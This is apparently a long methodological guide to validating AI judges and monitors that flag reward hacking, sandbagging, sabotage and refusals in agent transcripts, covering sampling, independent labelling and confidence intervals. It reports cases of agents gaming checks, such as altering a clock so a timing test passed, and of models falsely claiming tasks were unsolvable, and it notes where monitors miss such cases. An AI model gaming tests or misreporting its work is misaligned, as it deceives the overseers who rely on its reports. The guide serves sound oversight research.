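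The monitors gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10. METR summarised their performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (called AUC in the study of restored images). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging a transcript changes.

Suppose three cheating runs score 9, 6 and 2, and four honest runs score 3, 1, 0 and 0. Pairing each cheating run with each honest run gives 12 pairs. The cheating run scores higher in 11 of them, all except 2 against 3. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the cheating run scores higher, so here it is 11/12, or about 0.92.

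METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Using a monitor also requires choosing a threshold for flagging runs. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on 5% of benign runs, and at that threshold the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If 20 of 1,000 runs involved reward hacking and the rest were benign, the monitor would flag about 17 of the 20, along with 49 benign runs.

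The test was easier than real use in one respect. For each behaviour, METR compared runs that showed it with benign runs and left out runs with other kinds of misbehaviour. The results for reward hacking are noisy because there were few examples. The AUROC of one monitor, o4-mini, could plausibly lie from 0.79 to 0.89.

The same monitor missed a blatant case. An agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the true running time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor gave the run a score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

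In METR's tests, hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking, although METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning. For sandbagging, hiding the reasoning made the monitors worse. The effect can also depend on the judge. In Quan and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. The transcripts of the company in the earlier example contain no reasoning, so the company should remove the reasoning from any public runs it uses for validation.

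METR concludes that a strong result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. It isn't sufficient because natural examples are few, prompted ones are often obvious, and some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript, for instance when a model imitates the ordinary mistakes of a weaker one. It may not be necessary because some of the labels cover behaviour that can be harmless, such as a model reasoning about what kind of task it has been given. A monitor that ignored such reasoning would score lower on MALT but might still be useful.

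### Runs that the judge may have seen before

A judge whose training data included a public collection may repeat the published label from that data instead of working out the verdict. Any model trained since April 2025 could have been trained on AgentRewardBench, and might then be more accurate on it than on new runs of the same kind.

METR limited this risk by publishing only the 7,179 of the 10,919 runs that were on tasks already public. It withheld the rest partly to keep a set for later tests that no model had seen. Quan and colleagues made sure that identical prompts did not appear in both their training and test data. They acknowledge that paraphrased prompts could still appear in both, and that the models' original training data may have included the collections.

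Even without memorising examples, a judge can learn patterns specific to a collection. When Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on examples from all six sources, its AUROC on new examples from those sources was 0.997. They repeated the training six times, leaving out a different source each time and testing on it. The average AUROC on the omitted sources was 0.895, and on one of them, School of Reward Hacks, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. The model's score on familiar sources was therefore a poor guide to its performance on an unfamiliar one.

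A team can sensibly use public collections to develop the judge and private runs to measure the accuracy it reports. If the judge does much better on the public runs, it may have memorised them, although the private runs could just be harder.

### Choosing which runs to label

Most teams have far more runs than they can label. Reading only the runs that the judge flagged takes the least work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a check of this kind, in which the researchers read a sample of the logs that their automated analysis had flagged, and correctly describes it as a check of precision.

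Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 runs for cheating and reviewers confirm 15. Precision is 75%, but reviewers who check only the flagged runs can't tell whether the other 980 contain 5 cases of cheating or 45.

| | 5 missed cases | 45 missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs that reviewers confirm | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 15/20, or 75% | 15/60, or 25% |
| Missed cases expected among 100 random unflagged runs | 0.5 | 4.6 |
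| Chance that those 100 runs contain none | 58% | under 1% |

Reading 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs is usually enough to tell these two situations apart. It would not measure the sensitivity precisely, but a team that found four or five missed cases would know that 75% was far too high.

Suppose the true number of missed cases is 5, so 20 runs in total involve cheating, and the team can label only 120 runs. A random sample is the simplest choice, and the share of cheating in it directly estimates the share in all 1,000 runs. But the sample would contain only two or three cheating runs on average, far too few to measure sensitivity.

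In a stratified sample, the team divides the runs into groups and samples each group separately. It could label all 20 flagged runs and 100 random unflagged ones, which would give it 15 or 16 cheating runs. Flagged runs are over-represented in this sample, so the team has to weight the results before applying them to all 1,000 runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend stratifying by the agent's result and the judge's confidence as well as by the judge's verdict. For a first look at a set of logs, they also suggest reading transcripts of different lengths, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent might have used a shortcut.

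An enriched sample is weighted towards runs that are likely to be positive. If the cheating consists of looking up answers, the team can search for every run in which the agent used the internet, then read those runs closely. Dubois and colleagues suggest this approach for rare behaviour. If the search finds 100 unflagged runs that include 4 of the 5 missed cases, the team will have 19 cheating runs among its 120.

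This search gave the best results of the three, but they are the hardest to interpret. The agent cheated in 16% of the labelled runs, compared with 2% of all runs. The honest labelled runs are also unusual because the agent used the internet in most of them, which may make false alarms more likely than they are overall. The search would also have missed any run in which the agent cheated by altering a test. Finding out whether this happened often requires adding a random sample of the runs outside the search.

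A good compromise for most teams would be to reserve part of the budget for runs drawn at random from everything the pipeline receives, and to spend the rest on flagged runs and likely misses. The random runs also give reviewers a chance to notice behaviour nobody thought to search for.

### When there are no confident examples

No sampling method helps if nobody knows of a natural example, as was the case for METR with severe sandbagging. A team can still measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, because nearly every flag will be false if the behaviour is rare enough. If a judge flags 30 of 1,000 ordinary runs and one of them really is sandbagging, the other 29 are false alarms, a rate of about 3%. The team has to measure sensitivity on constructed cases, and should report it as sensitivity to those cases only.

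Some properties are hard to label even in a constructed case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue this about strategic deception, in which a system tries to bring about some outcome by creating a false belief. A transcript records what the model wrote, but whether it counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believed and wanted. They identify three ways labels can go wrong.

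Behaviour that misleads people may be just a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model whose developers trained it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the insect. Researchers can't tell the difference from a single transcript. They have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

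The model may also be roleplaying. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a security breach to hide from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that the documents were safe, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it nearly always said that it was Gemini.

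Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim under further questioning. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

Researchers can avoid the telltale instruction by training the behaviour into a model, which they then call a model organism. Smith and colleagues once hoped that this would settle the labels. They now think the main problem remains, because fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, and researchers still have to establish whether it believes what they tried to teach it. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are usually clear when the model states its intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases may pass just by recognising the statement.

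Natural behaviour has an advantage here, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But it also has more possible innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that models at the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. They conclude that researchers lacked the labelled examples needed to show that a deception detector worked, even if it did.

The argument is convincing for properties that depend on intention, but many evaluation pipelines can avoid measuring those. Reviewers can see in a transcript whether an agent deleted a failing test, or reported success after the test output showed a failure. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that specific behaviours like these may be easier to detect. The resulting claim is narrower, because validating a judge on false reports of success does not validate it as a detector of deception.

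### From written cases to natural ones

The five main ways of obtaining a positive case support different claims.

| Kind of case | How people obtain it | What a good result supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Someone writes the whole transcript | The pipeline is connected, and the judge recognises a plain example | The case contains only what its writer imagined |
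| Inserted | Someone adds a fault to a real run | The judge can find that kind of fault in realistic surroundings | Real faults may occur in places where they are harder to notice |
| Prompted | Someone instructs a real model to misbehave | The judge can recognise misbehaviour that a model carried out itself | The instruction may leave clues, or the model may be acting a part |
| Trained-in | Researchers train a model to misbehave | The judge can recognise misbehaviour without an instruction in the transcript | The behaviour may be a narrow reflex |
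| Natural | A real model misbehaves without anyone arranging it | The judge's sensitivity on such runs, if the sample and labels are sound | Cases may be rare, and their labels uncertain |

The order reflects how closely the cases resemble those a pipeline will process in use. Labels are often less certain for the more realistic cases. Someone who inserts a wrong dose into a medical record knows that it is there, but reviewers of a natural run may disagree about whether anything went wrong. A few natural cases with doubtful labels can therefore be weaker evidence than a larger set of inserted faults, particularly for showing that a judge is bad. The order of prompted and trained-in cases is also debatable, because a cleverly prompted model may behave more realistically than one with a crude trained habit.

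Quan and colleagues record for each example whether the behaviour arose naturally or was elicited, and how the label was checked. Users can then report results for natural and elicited examples separately, which matters when one kind is much more common. MALT, for example, has 1,505 prompted runs and 103 natural reward hacks. A monitor that caught 95% of the prompted runs and 40% of the natural reward hacks would catch 91% of the two combined.

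## Getting labels that do not depend on the pipeline

Runs from real systems need labels before they can be used to measure accuracy, and the labels can depend on the pipeline even when the runs don't. The person who wrote the judge's instructions may also label the runs, or labellers may see the judge's verdict before they decide. Some teams get labels from a second model or from the prompt that produced the run. In each case, a label can repeat the judge's mistake, which the comparison then counts as correct.

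### How wrong labels change measured accuracy

When the verdict is yes or no, a grader matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. This gives:

measured accuracy = 1 − grader's error rate − labels' error rate + 2 × share of runs where both are wrong

Suppose the grader is right on 92% of runs, and so are the labels. The result depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap between the mistakes | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
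|---|---|---|
| By chance only | 0.6% | 85.3% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 4.8% | 93.5% |
| Exactly the same runs | 8% | 100% |

The grader's true accuracy is 92% in every row. Its measured accuracy is too low when its mistakes overlap with the labelling mistakes only by chance, and too high when it is also wrong on more than half of the wrongly labelled runs. The middle row is realistic, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading judges whose accuracy averaged about 92%.

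Label errors that are independent of the pipeline also limit a grader's measured accuracy. If METR is right that 6% of the unreviewed labels in MALT are wrong, a perfect grader would score only 94% on those runs.

Wrong labels distort results most when positives are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the labellers find all 20 but also mark 10 honest runs as cheating. A perfect judge would flag only 20 of the 30 labelled positives, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%, even though its measured accuracy would be 99%. A second person should therefore recheck every run labelled positive, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

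### When one person writes the rubric and the labels

Dubois and colleagues, from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, built a scanner for refusals after agents scored unexpectedly low on hacking challenges and some transcripts showed them refusing to continue. The scanner sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (refusing persistently and never attempting the task).

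Only one researcher labelled the validation set, because classifying refusals was "relatively objective". On 400 samples, the scanner matched 99.0% of the four-way labels and had an F1 of 0.998 on whether the agent refused at all. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model the team validated.

While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some models gave up on a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. The definition of indirect refusal didn't mention this, so the team widened it and ran the scanner again. The team reports that the change helped but gives no new score.

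The 99.0% accuracy shows that the scanner applied the original definition almost exactly as the researcher did, which is useful because an earlier keyword search had missed refusals in unexpected wording. But if both labelled an abandoned task "no refusal", the comparison counted the scanner's label as correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 400 runs included 40 refusals, all caught by the scanner, and 20 abandoned tasks that both had labelled "no refusal". Under the wider definition, which counts those 20 tasks as refusals, accuracy would fall from 99% to 94%, and sensitivity from 100% to 67%.

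Dubois and colleagues recommend a single careful labeller for objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded, and several for subjective ones, such as tone. This is sensible, but refusal is a harder case than they suggest. People may apply a definition of refusal consistently, but somebody still has to choose it, and the definition used here changed after the test. A second labeller who had not worked on the scanner might have asked about abandoned tasks earlier. But one who followed the written definition exactly would have repeated the omission, so labellers need a way to flag runs where the definition works badly.

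This kind of dependence usually makes measured accuracy too high, but it can also make accuracy look too low if the author labels according to an idea that is missing from the judge's instructions. To prevent both errors, someone else should label the runs from a description of the behaviour, without seeing the judge's prompt. If the definition changes, the team should relabel the old runs and measure accuracy on new ones.

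### When labellers see the verdict first

People tend to accept plausible suggestions, so reviewing a judge's verdict may not be an independent check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this tendency in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people tagged each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw tags GPT-4 had proposed, and others saw no suggestions.

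The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen the tags.

The workers were no faster with suggestions and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Suggestions also made the workers agree more. Without help, 8% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by all five workers, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance. High agreement between labellers therefore does not guarantee that they reached their verdicts independently.

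These were non-experts doing a task with several defensible answers, and other studies have found smaller effects. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people doing a more objective task had only a weak tendency to under-report an AI system's errors. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people who marked up the grammar of sentences were about as accurate when they corrected a program's output as when they started from scratch, and starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found clear bias in some image collections and little or none in another. Most teams could copy its method, because it only requires collecting a small set of labels without suggestions and comparing them with the rest.

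Hiding only the verdict under test may not be enough. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) tested parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser appeared to make 34% to 49% fewer errors, depending on the measure, when people had made the answer key by editing that parser's output. Editing a different parser's output also raised the scores, because the two parsers made some of the same mistakes.

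Blind labelling takes more work. *RobustMAD* (2026) showed five experts a judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and asked whether they agreed. It acknowledged that blind scoring would reduce anchoring, but considered it too laborious for experts to assign five scores per answer. It instead used experts who hadn't helped prepare the questions and answers. This guards against experts defending their own work, but they could still anchor on the judge's score. Blind labelling is easier when the verdict is simpler. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), auditors marked 450 answers right or wrong without seeing the judge's score or reasons. They disagreed with the judge on 31 answers, 22 wrong ones it had passed and 9 right ones it had failed.

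A judge's output can still help people correct their labels if they see it only after recording their own judgements, as annotators did for *WhoSaidIt* (2026). People labelling large batches had missed about half of the examples of many labels, and the model found some of them. But a team that rechecks only the disagreements will correct labels where the judge was right and leave the mistakes that the judge shares, which raises measured accuracy. The team should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, and report accuracy against both the original blind labels and the corrected ones.

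### When another model supplies the labels

A second model is a cheap source of labels, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

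They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever the key itself was wrong. An old model's labels may therefore be particularly likely to understate a new judge's accuracy.

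Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when nine models judged written answers without an answer key. Every judge favoured models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

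Using a different company's model may help only a little. The three judges in the earlier table, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from three companies, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, however, found higher correlations within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

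Adding more models has the same limitation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to convert a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

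Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. A team that has only model-made labels should name the model and report "agreement with" it instead of accuracy.

Teams can also check whether a judge favours one family of models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with those of people who hadn't seen the judge's. The judge's ratings were higher than the people's by 0.33 points for GPT models and 0.16 for Claude models. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the model that judged conversations and played the user in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 agent tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of three agents whether Claude, Gemini or GPT filled those roles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second to third under GPT-5.4. Swapping judges can reveal favouritism, but not mistakes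 that all the judges make.

### When the label comes from the prompt

A team that instructs a model to sabotage a task might label the run "sabotage" without reading it. Such labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose the team gives this instruction in 100 runs, and the model follows it in 80 but works honestly in the other 20. A judge that flags 76 of the 80 and none of the 20 has a sensitivity of 95%, but its measured sensitivity against these labels would be 76%. A judge that only detects traces of the instruction would flag all 100 runs and have a measured sensitivity of 100%, even if it couldn't recognise sabotage.

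An instruction to sabotage is a good reason to expect sabotage, but people still need to confirm from the agent's actions that it happened. They should do this using a transcript from which the instruction and any mention of it have been removed.

### Two blind labellers and a written definition

The labelling procedure starts with a definition that two people could apply to the same transcript and reach the same label. For example, "the agent changed, removed or bypassed a test so that failing code would pass" is better than "the agent cheated". The definition should also specify what evidence labellers may use and how to treat foreseeable borderline cases, such as an agent that deletes a test and later restores it.

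The labellers then do a trial round on perhaps 20 runs that will not be in the validation set. They compare their verdicts, and the team rewrites any part of the definition that the labellers read differently. Training probably helps, but it can also make people copy the rubric's mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one annotator agreed with an automated judge on 74.1% of responses in an early study and on 80.0% in another after training on the judge's rubric. The increase doesn't show that the judge was right more often than the first study suggested, because the training could have brought the annotator's verdicts closer to the judge's.

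Two people then label every run separately. They should not see the grader's verdict, each other's labels or the reason for selecting a run. Dubois and colleagues add that labellers ideally shouldn't know what result the researchers expect, and that researchers who label runs for their own scanner should shuffle the runs first.

The team can then measure agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently passed or failed 60 outputs of an AI application. The published agreement rates imply these counts:

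| | Second person passed | Second person failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person passed | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| First person failed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 54 | 6 | 60 |

They agreed on 50 of the 60, or 83.3%. But the first person passed 80% of the outputs and the second passed 90%, so they would often have agreed even if their verdicts were unrelated:

expected agreement = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

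kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.833 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.36

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The second person also agreed with the application's automated release gate on 63.3% of the outputs, but the kappa was exactly 0.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If both people had failed half of the outputs, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.67. It is therefore best to publish the full table. Here, the table shows that both people failed only 4 of the 14 outputs that at least one of them failed, so a judge's sensitivity to failures would depend heavily on whose labels the team used.

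When the two labellers disagree, they adjudicate by discussing the evidence or having a third person decide, still without knowing the grader's verdict. The team should keep the original labels, because the adjudicated ones don't show how often the labellers disagreed.

Some runs will have no settled answer even after discussion. Suppose 12 of 200 runs are unsettled, and the grader is right on 176 of the other 188. Its accuracy is 93.6% on the settled runs, but it would be between 88% and 94% on all 200, depending on how many of the 12 it got right. Dropping the 12 without saying so would hide that accuracy might be as low as 88%.

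### How often people agree about agents' runs

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs in which four agents operated apps on simulated Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled whether the runs succeeded, with two to four students on each run. Any two students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they then settled their disagreements by discussion. Successful runs count as positives and make up 52.8% of the total.

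Thirty combinations of judging method and model matched the final labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs. The best judge agreed with the final labels more often than two people agreed with each other. Agreement between people therefore did not limit how well a judge could match the final labels, although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* suggests that it does for subjective ratings.

This happens because either person's mistakes can lower the agreement between them. If each student was right on 94% of runs and their mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of runs. Discussion should remove some of those mistakes, so a good judge can match the final labels more often than one student matches another. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports the same pattern for a judge compared with the average of several people's scores. By the rough estimate above,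 a single student would still be more accurate than the best judge.

Wang and colleagues also looked for runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, 30 of which were successes marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, of which 71 were failures marked as successes. The two lists share 22 runs, which they suggest are genuinely ambiguous. Some of the 22 could also be mislabelled, so they would be good runs to recheck first, along with a random sample of runs on which the judges and labels agree.

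### Execution results and database states

A test result or database record doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript, so it is unlikely to repeat a judge's mistakes. It can serve as an independent label if somebody outside the team wrote the check and the pipeline doesn't use it. But programmed checks cover only what their writers thought to check, which is how an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of TAU-bench's airline tasks.

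The mobile benchmark includes 205 runs from AndroidWorld, whose tasks come with programs that inspect the state of the phone. These programs matched the human labels on 94.6% of the runs, while three judges based on different models matched them on 88.8% to 92.2%. The programs and the human labels disagreed on about 11 runs, and the comparison can't show which were right.

People and programs tend to miss different things. A person working from screenshots may not be able to tell whether an app saved a setting, while a program can read the setting but may not check whether the agent also deleted a contact. A team that has both kinds of label should compare them and inspect each disagreement. Labellers should also see the relevant logs and final state, because a person who reads only what the judge reads will miss some of the same errors.

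### Claw-Eval's blind studies

Ye and colleagues gave their labellers this wider evidence. Claw-Eval's pipeline combines programmed checks with a judge and uses the agent's transcript, the logs of the services it contacted and the final state of its files. In three studies, two doctoral students in computer science separately labelled each case without seeing the automatic grade. They worked from written instructions after practising on shared examples, and adjudication settled their disagreements. It isn't clear whether the students had helped build the benchmark, so their labels may not be fully independent.

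The first study tested 27 cases in which the pipeline had reported a problem and a simpler judge, given only the conversation, had not. Ye and colleagues mixed in 100 cases on which the two systems agreed and didn't tell the students which were which.

| Cases | Number | Students agreed with the pipeline | Students agreed with the simpler judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed safety violations | 12 | 12 | 0 |
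| Disputed failures to recover from an error | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Both systems reported a problem | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Neither system reported a problem | 50 | 48 | 48 |

This is good evidence that the extra problems the pipeline reported were mostly real. One of the 15 recovery cases is unaccounted for, even though the students had to agree with one system or the other on a yes-or-no question. The 27 cases also include none that only the simpler judge had flagged, so the study doesn't test whether that judge caught anything the pipeline missed. The 100 added cases were also useful, because the students thought both systems were wrong on five of them, and comparing the systems with each other would not have revealed those errors.

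In the second study, the students examined the rubrics for 180 tasks. They judged that 94.4% of the rubrics matched the ability the task was meant to test, 96.1% covered the main conditions for success, and 97.2% relied on evidence available to the grader. Reviewers auditing the refusal scanner's definition in a similar way could have asked about abandoned tasks, an issue they could not have found from the scanner's 99.0% score.

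In the third study, the students scored 300 randomly chosen rubric items that the pipeline leaves to a judge. The judge's score exactly matched the adjudicated human label on 95.0% of them, and a second sample of the same size gave about the same result. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed before adjudication, or whether the judge's incorrect scores were mostly too high or too low. Errors mostly in one direction could noticeably raise or lower the agents' scores even at 95% agreement.

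## Measuring the pipeline's error rates and choosing how many runs to label

Once a team has real runs with independent labels, it can measure how often its grader is wrong. It should first decide what error rates it could accept, then stop changing the grader. It should then grade the held-out runs once and report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each with an uncertainty interval.

### Setting the limits before the test

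*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends working out the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity of a medical test from the consequences of each kind of error. One example is a study of rules for diagnosing streptococcal throat infections in children. The researchers wanted a sensitivity of at least 85%, because a missed infection can spread or cause complications. They also wanted no more than 40 in every 100 children to receive antibiotics. About 35 of the 100 would be infected, and a rule with 85% sensitivity would correctly identify about 30 of them. That left 10 prescriptions for the 65 uninfected children, so the specificity had to be about 85% too.

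The company that wants to catch cheating by its coding agents can reason in the same way. Suppose its agents make 1,000 runs a week, about 20 of which involve cheating, and its staff can read 60 flagged transcripts a week. If the judge caught all 20, the staff would have time for 40 false alarms among the 980 honest runs, a rate of 4.1%. The judge therefore needs a specificity of about 96%. If the company can tolerate missing one cheating run in five, the judge also needs a sensitivity of at least 80%.

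The judge has to meet both limits, because a judge that flagged every run would have perfect sensitivity. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes meeting both limits as the standard rule for confirmatory studies of medical tests.

Korevaar and colleagues add that the whole confidence interval should lie above the limit. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. One of the throat-infection rules scored above 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, so the researchers did not accept it. Without a limit set in advance, they could easily have called the rule a success.

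### Freezing the grader

Before the test, the team freezes everything that can change a verdict: the judge's model version and prompt, the threshold for flagging a run, the parser, and the rule for runs the pipeline fails to grade. The team then runs the pipeline once on the held-out set.

A team can't test a grader on the labelled runs it used for tuning, because tuning fits the grader to the peculiarities of those runs. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the grader's prompt on the same 50 labelled runs, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 90% on average, by luck. The team would choose that version and report 90%, but it would still be right on only 80% of new runs. Real versions of a prompt tend to fail on many of the same runs, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

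Informal tuning, such as looking through a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt, counts too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until it gives the result they want.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) followed most of this advice. The researchers labelled 540 items for tuning a judge's prompt and kept another 108 for checking it. They then compared five judge models on both sets and chose one for its balance of agreement and cost. The 108 items were a fair test of the prompt, but the chosen model's score on them was biased slightly upward if that score influenced the choice. Testing the chosen model on a third labelled set would have avoided this bias.

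Runs should be split into tuning and test sets by task. If agents attempted each task ten times, all ten attempts at a task should go in the same set, because a prompt tuned on nine of them has in effect been tuned on the tenth too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the equivalent advice for texts by the same person, if the classifier will later be used on texts by new people.

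When a grader fails the test, the team should read its errors and fix them. The runs used in that test then become tuning data, and the next test needs new labelled runs, so keeping some in reserve is sensible.

### How much ten out of ten proves

If a judge misses a share *m* of all positives, the chance that it catches all of ten randomly chosen ones is (1 − *m*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is 25.9%. A judge that catches ten out of ten could therefore have a miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. For *n* positives and no misses, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

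| Positives labelled | Upper bound on the miss rate if the judge misses none | 95% interval for the miss rate if the judge misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

These figures account only for sampling error. They don't hold unless the positives are a random sample of real ones and the labels are correct. Ten hand-built fixtures are not a random sample, so passing all ten doesn't even establish that the miss rate on real runs is below 26%.

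The last column uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. If the judge catches *x* of *n* positives, the interval for its sensitivity is:

(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 27 of 30 caught, the interval is 28.92/33.84 ± (1.96/33.84) × √3.66, or 0.855 ± 0.111. The sensitivity is probably between 74% and 97%.

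The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 79% to 101% for the same result. For ten out of ten, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the sensitivity were known to be exactly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In some of Anglin's simulations with small samples and high performance, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

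The company needs to show that the judge misses fewer than 20% of cheating runs, and it hopes that the true figure is 10%. With 30 positives, the judge may miss at most 2, because a judge with a 20% miss rate would do that well less than 5% of the time. But a judge that really misses 10% would pass this test only 41% of the time, so a test this small is quite likely to reject a judge that is good enough. With 100 positives, the judge may miss up to 13, and the same judge would pass 88% of the time.

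Cheating is rare. At 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 5,000 runs to contain 100 cheating ones. Positives were more common in the throat-infection study, where 35% of the children were infected. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed 179 infected children, and therefore about 511 children in total (179/0.35), to show a sensitivity above 85% if the true value was 92%.

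General rules about the number of labels can mislead for the same reason. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, which is reasonable for correcting an average score. Thirty random runs from this company would contain fewer than one cheating run on average, so researchers would learn almost nothing about misses from them. They would learn something about false alarms, because nearly all the runs would be honest.

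In one real test, a panel of language models had high accuracy but missed most of the faulty items, much like the invented judge that never flagged anything. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences. Human judges did not support the official label for 5.5% of the pairs. The panel's accuracy was 94.9%, but it found only 11% of these faulty pairs, and only 29% of the pairs it flagged were faulty. A single human judge found 47% of the faulty pairs but had a lower accuracy of 86.9%.

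### Many verdicts from few runs

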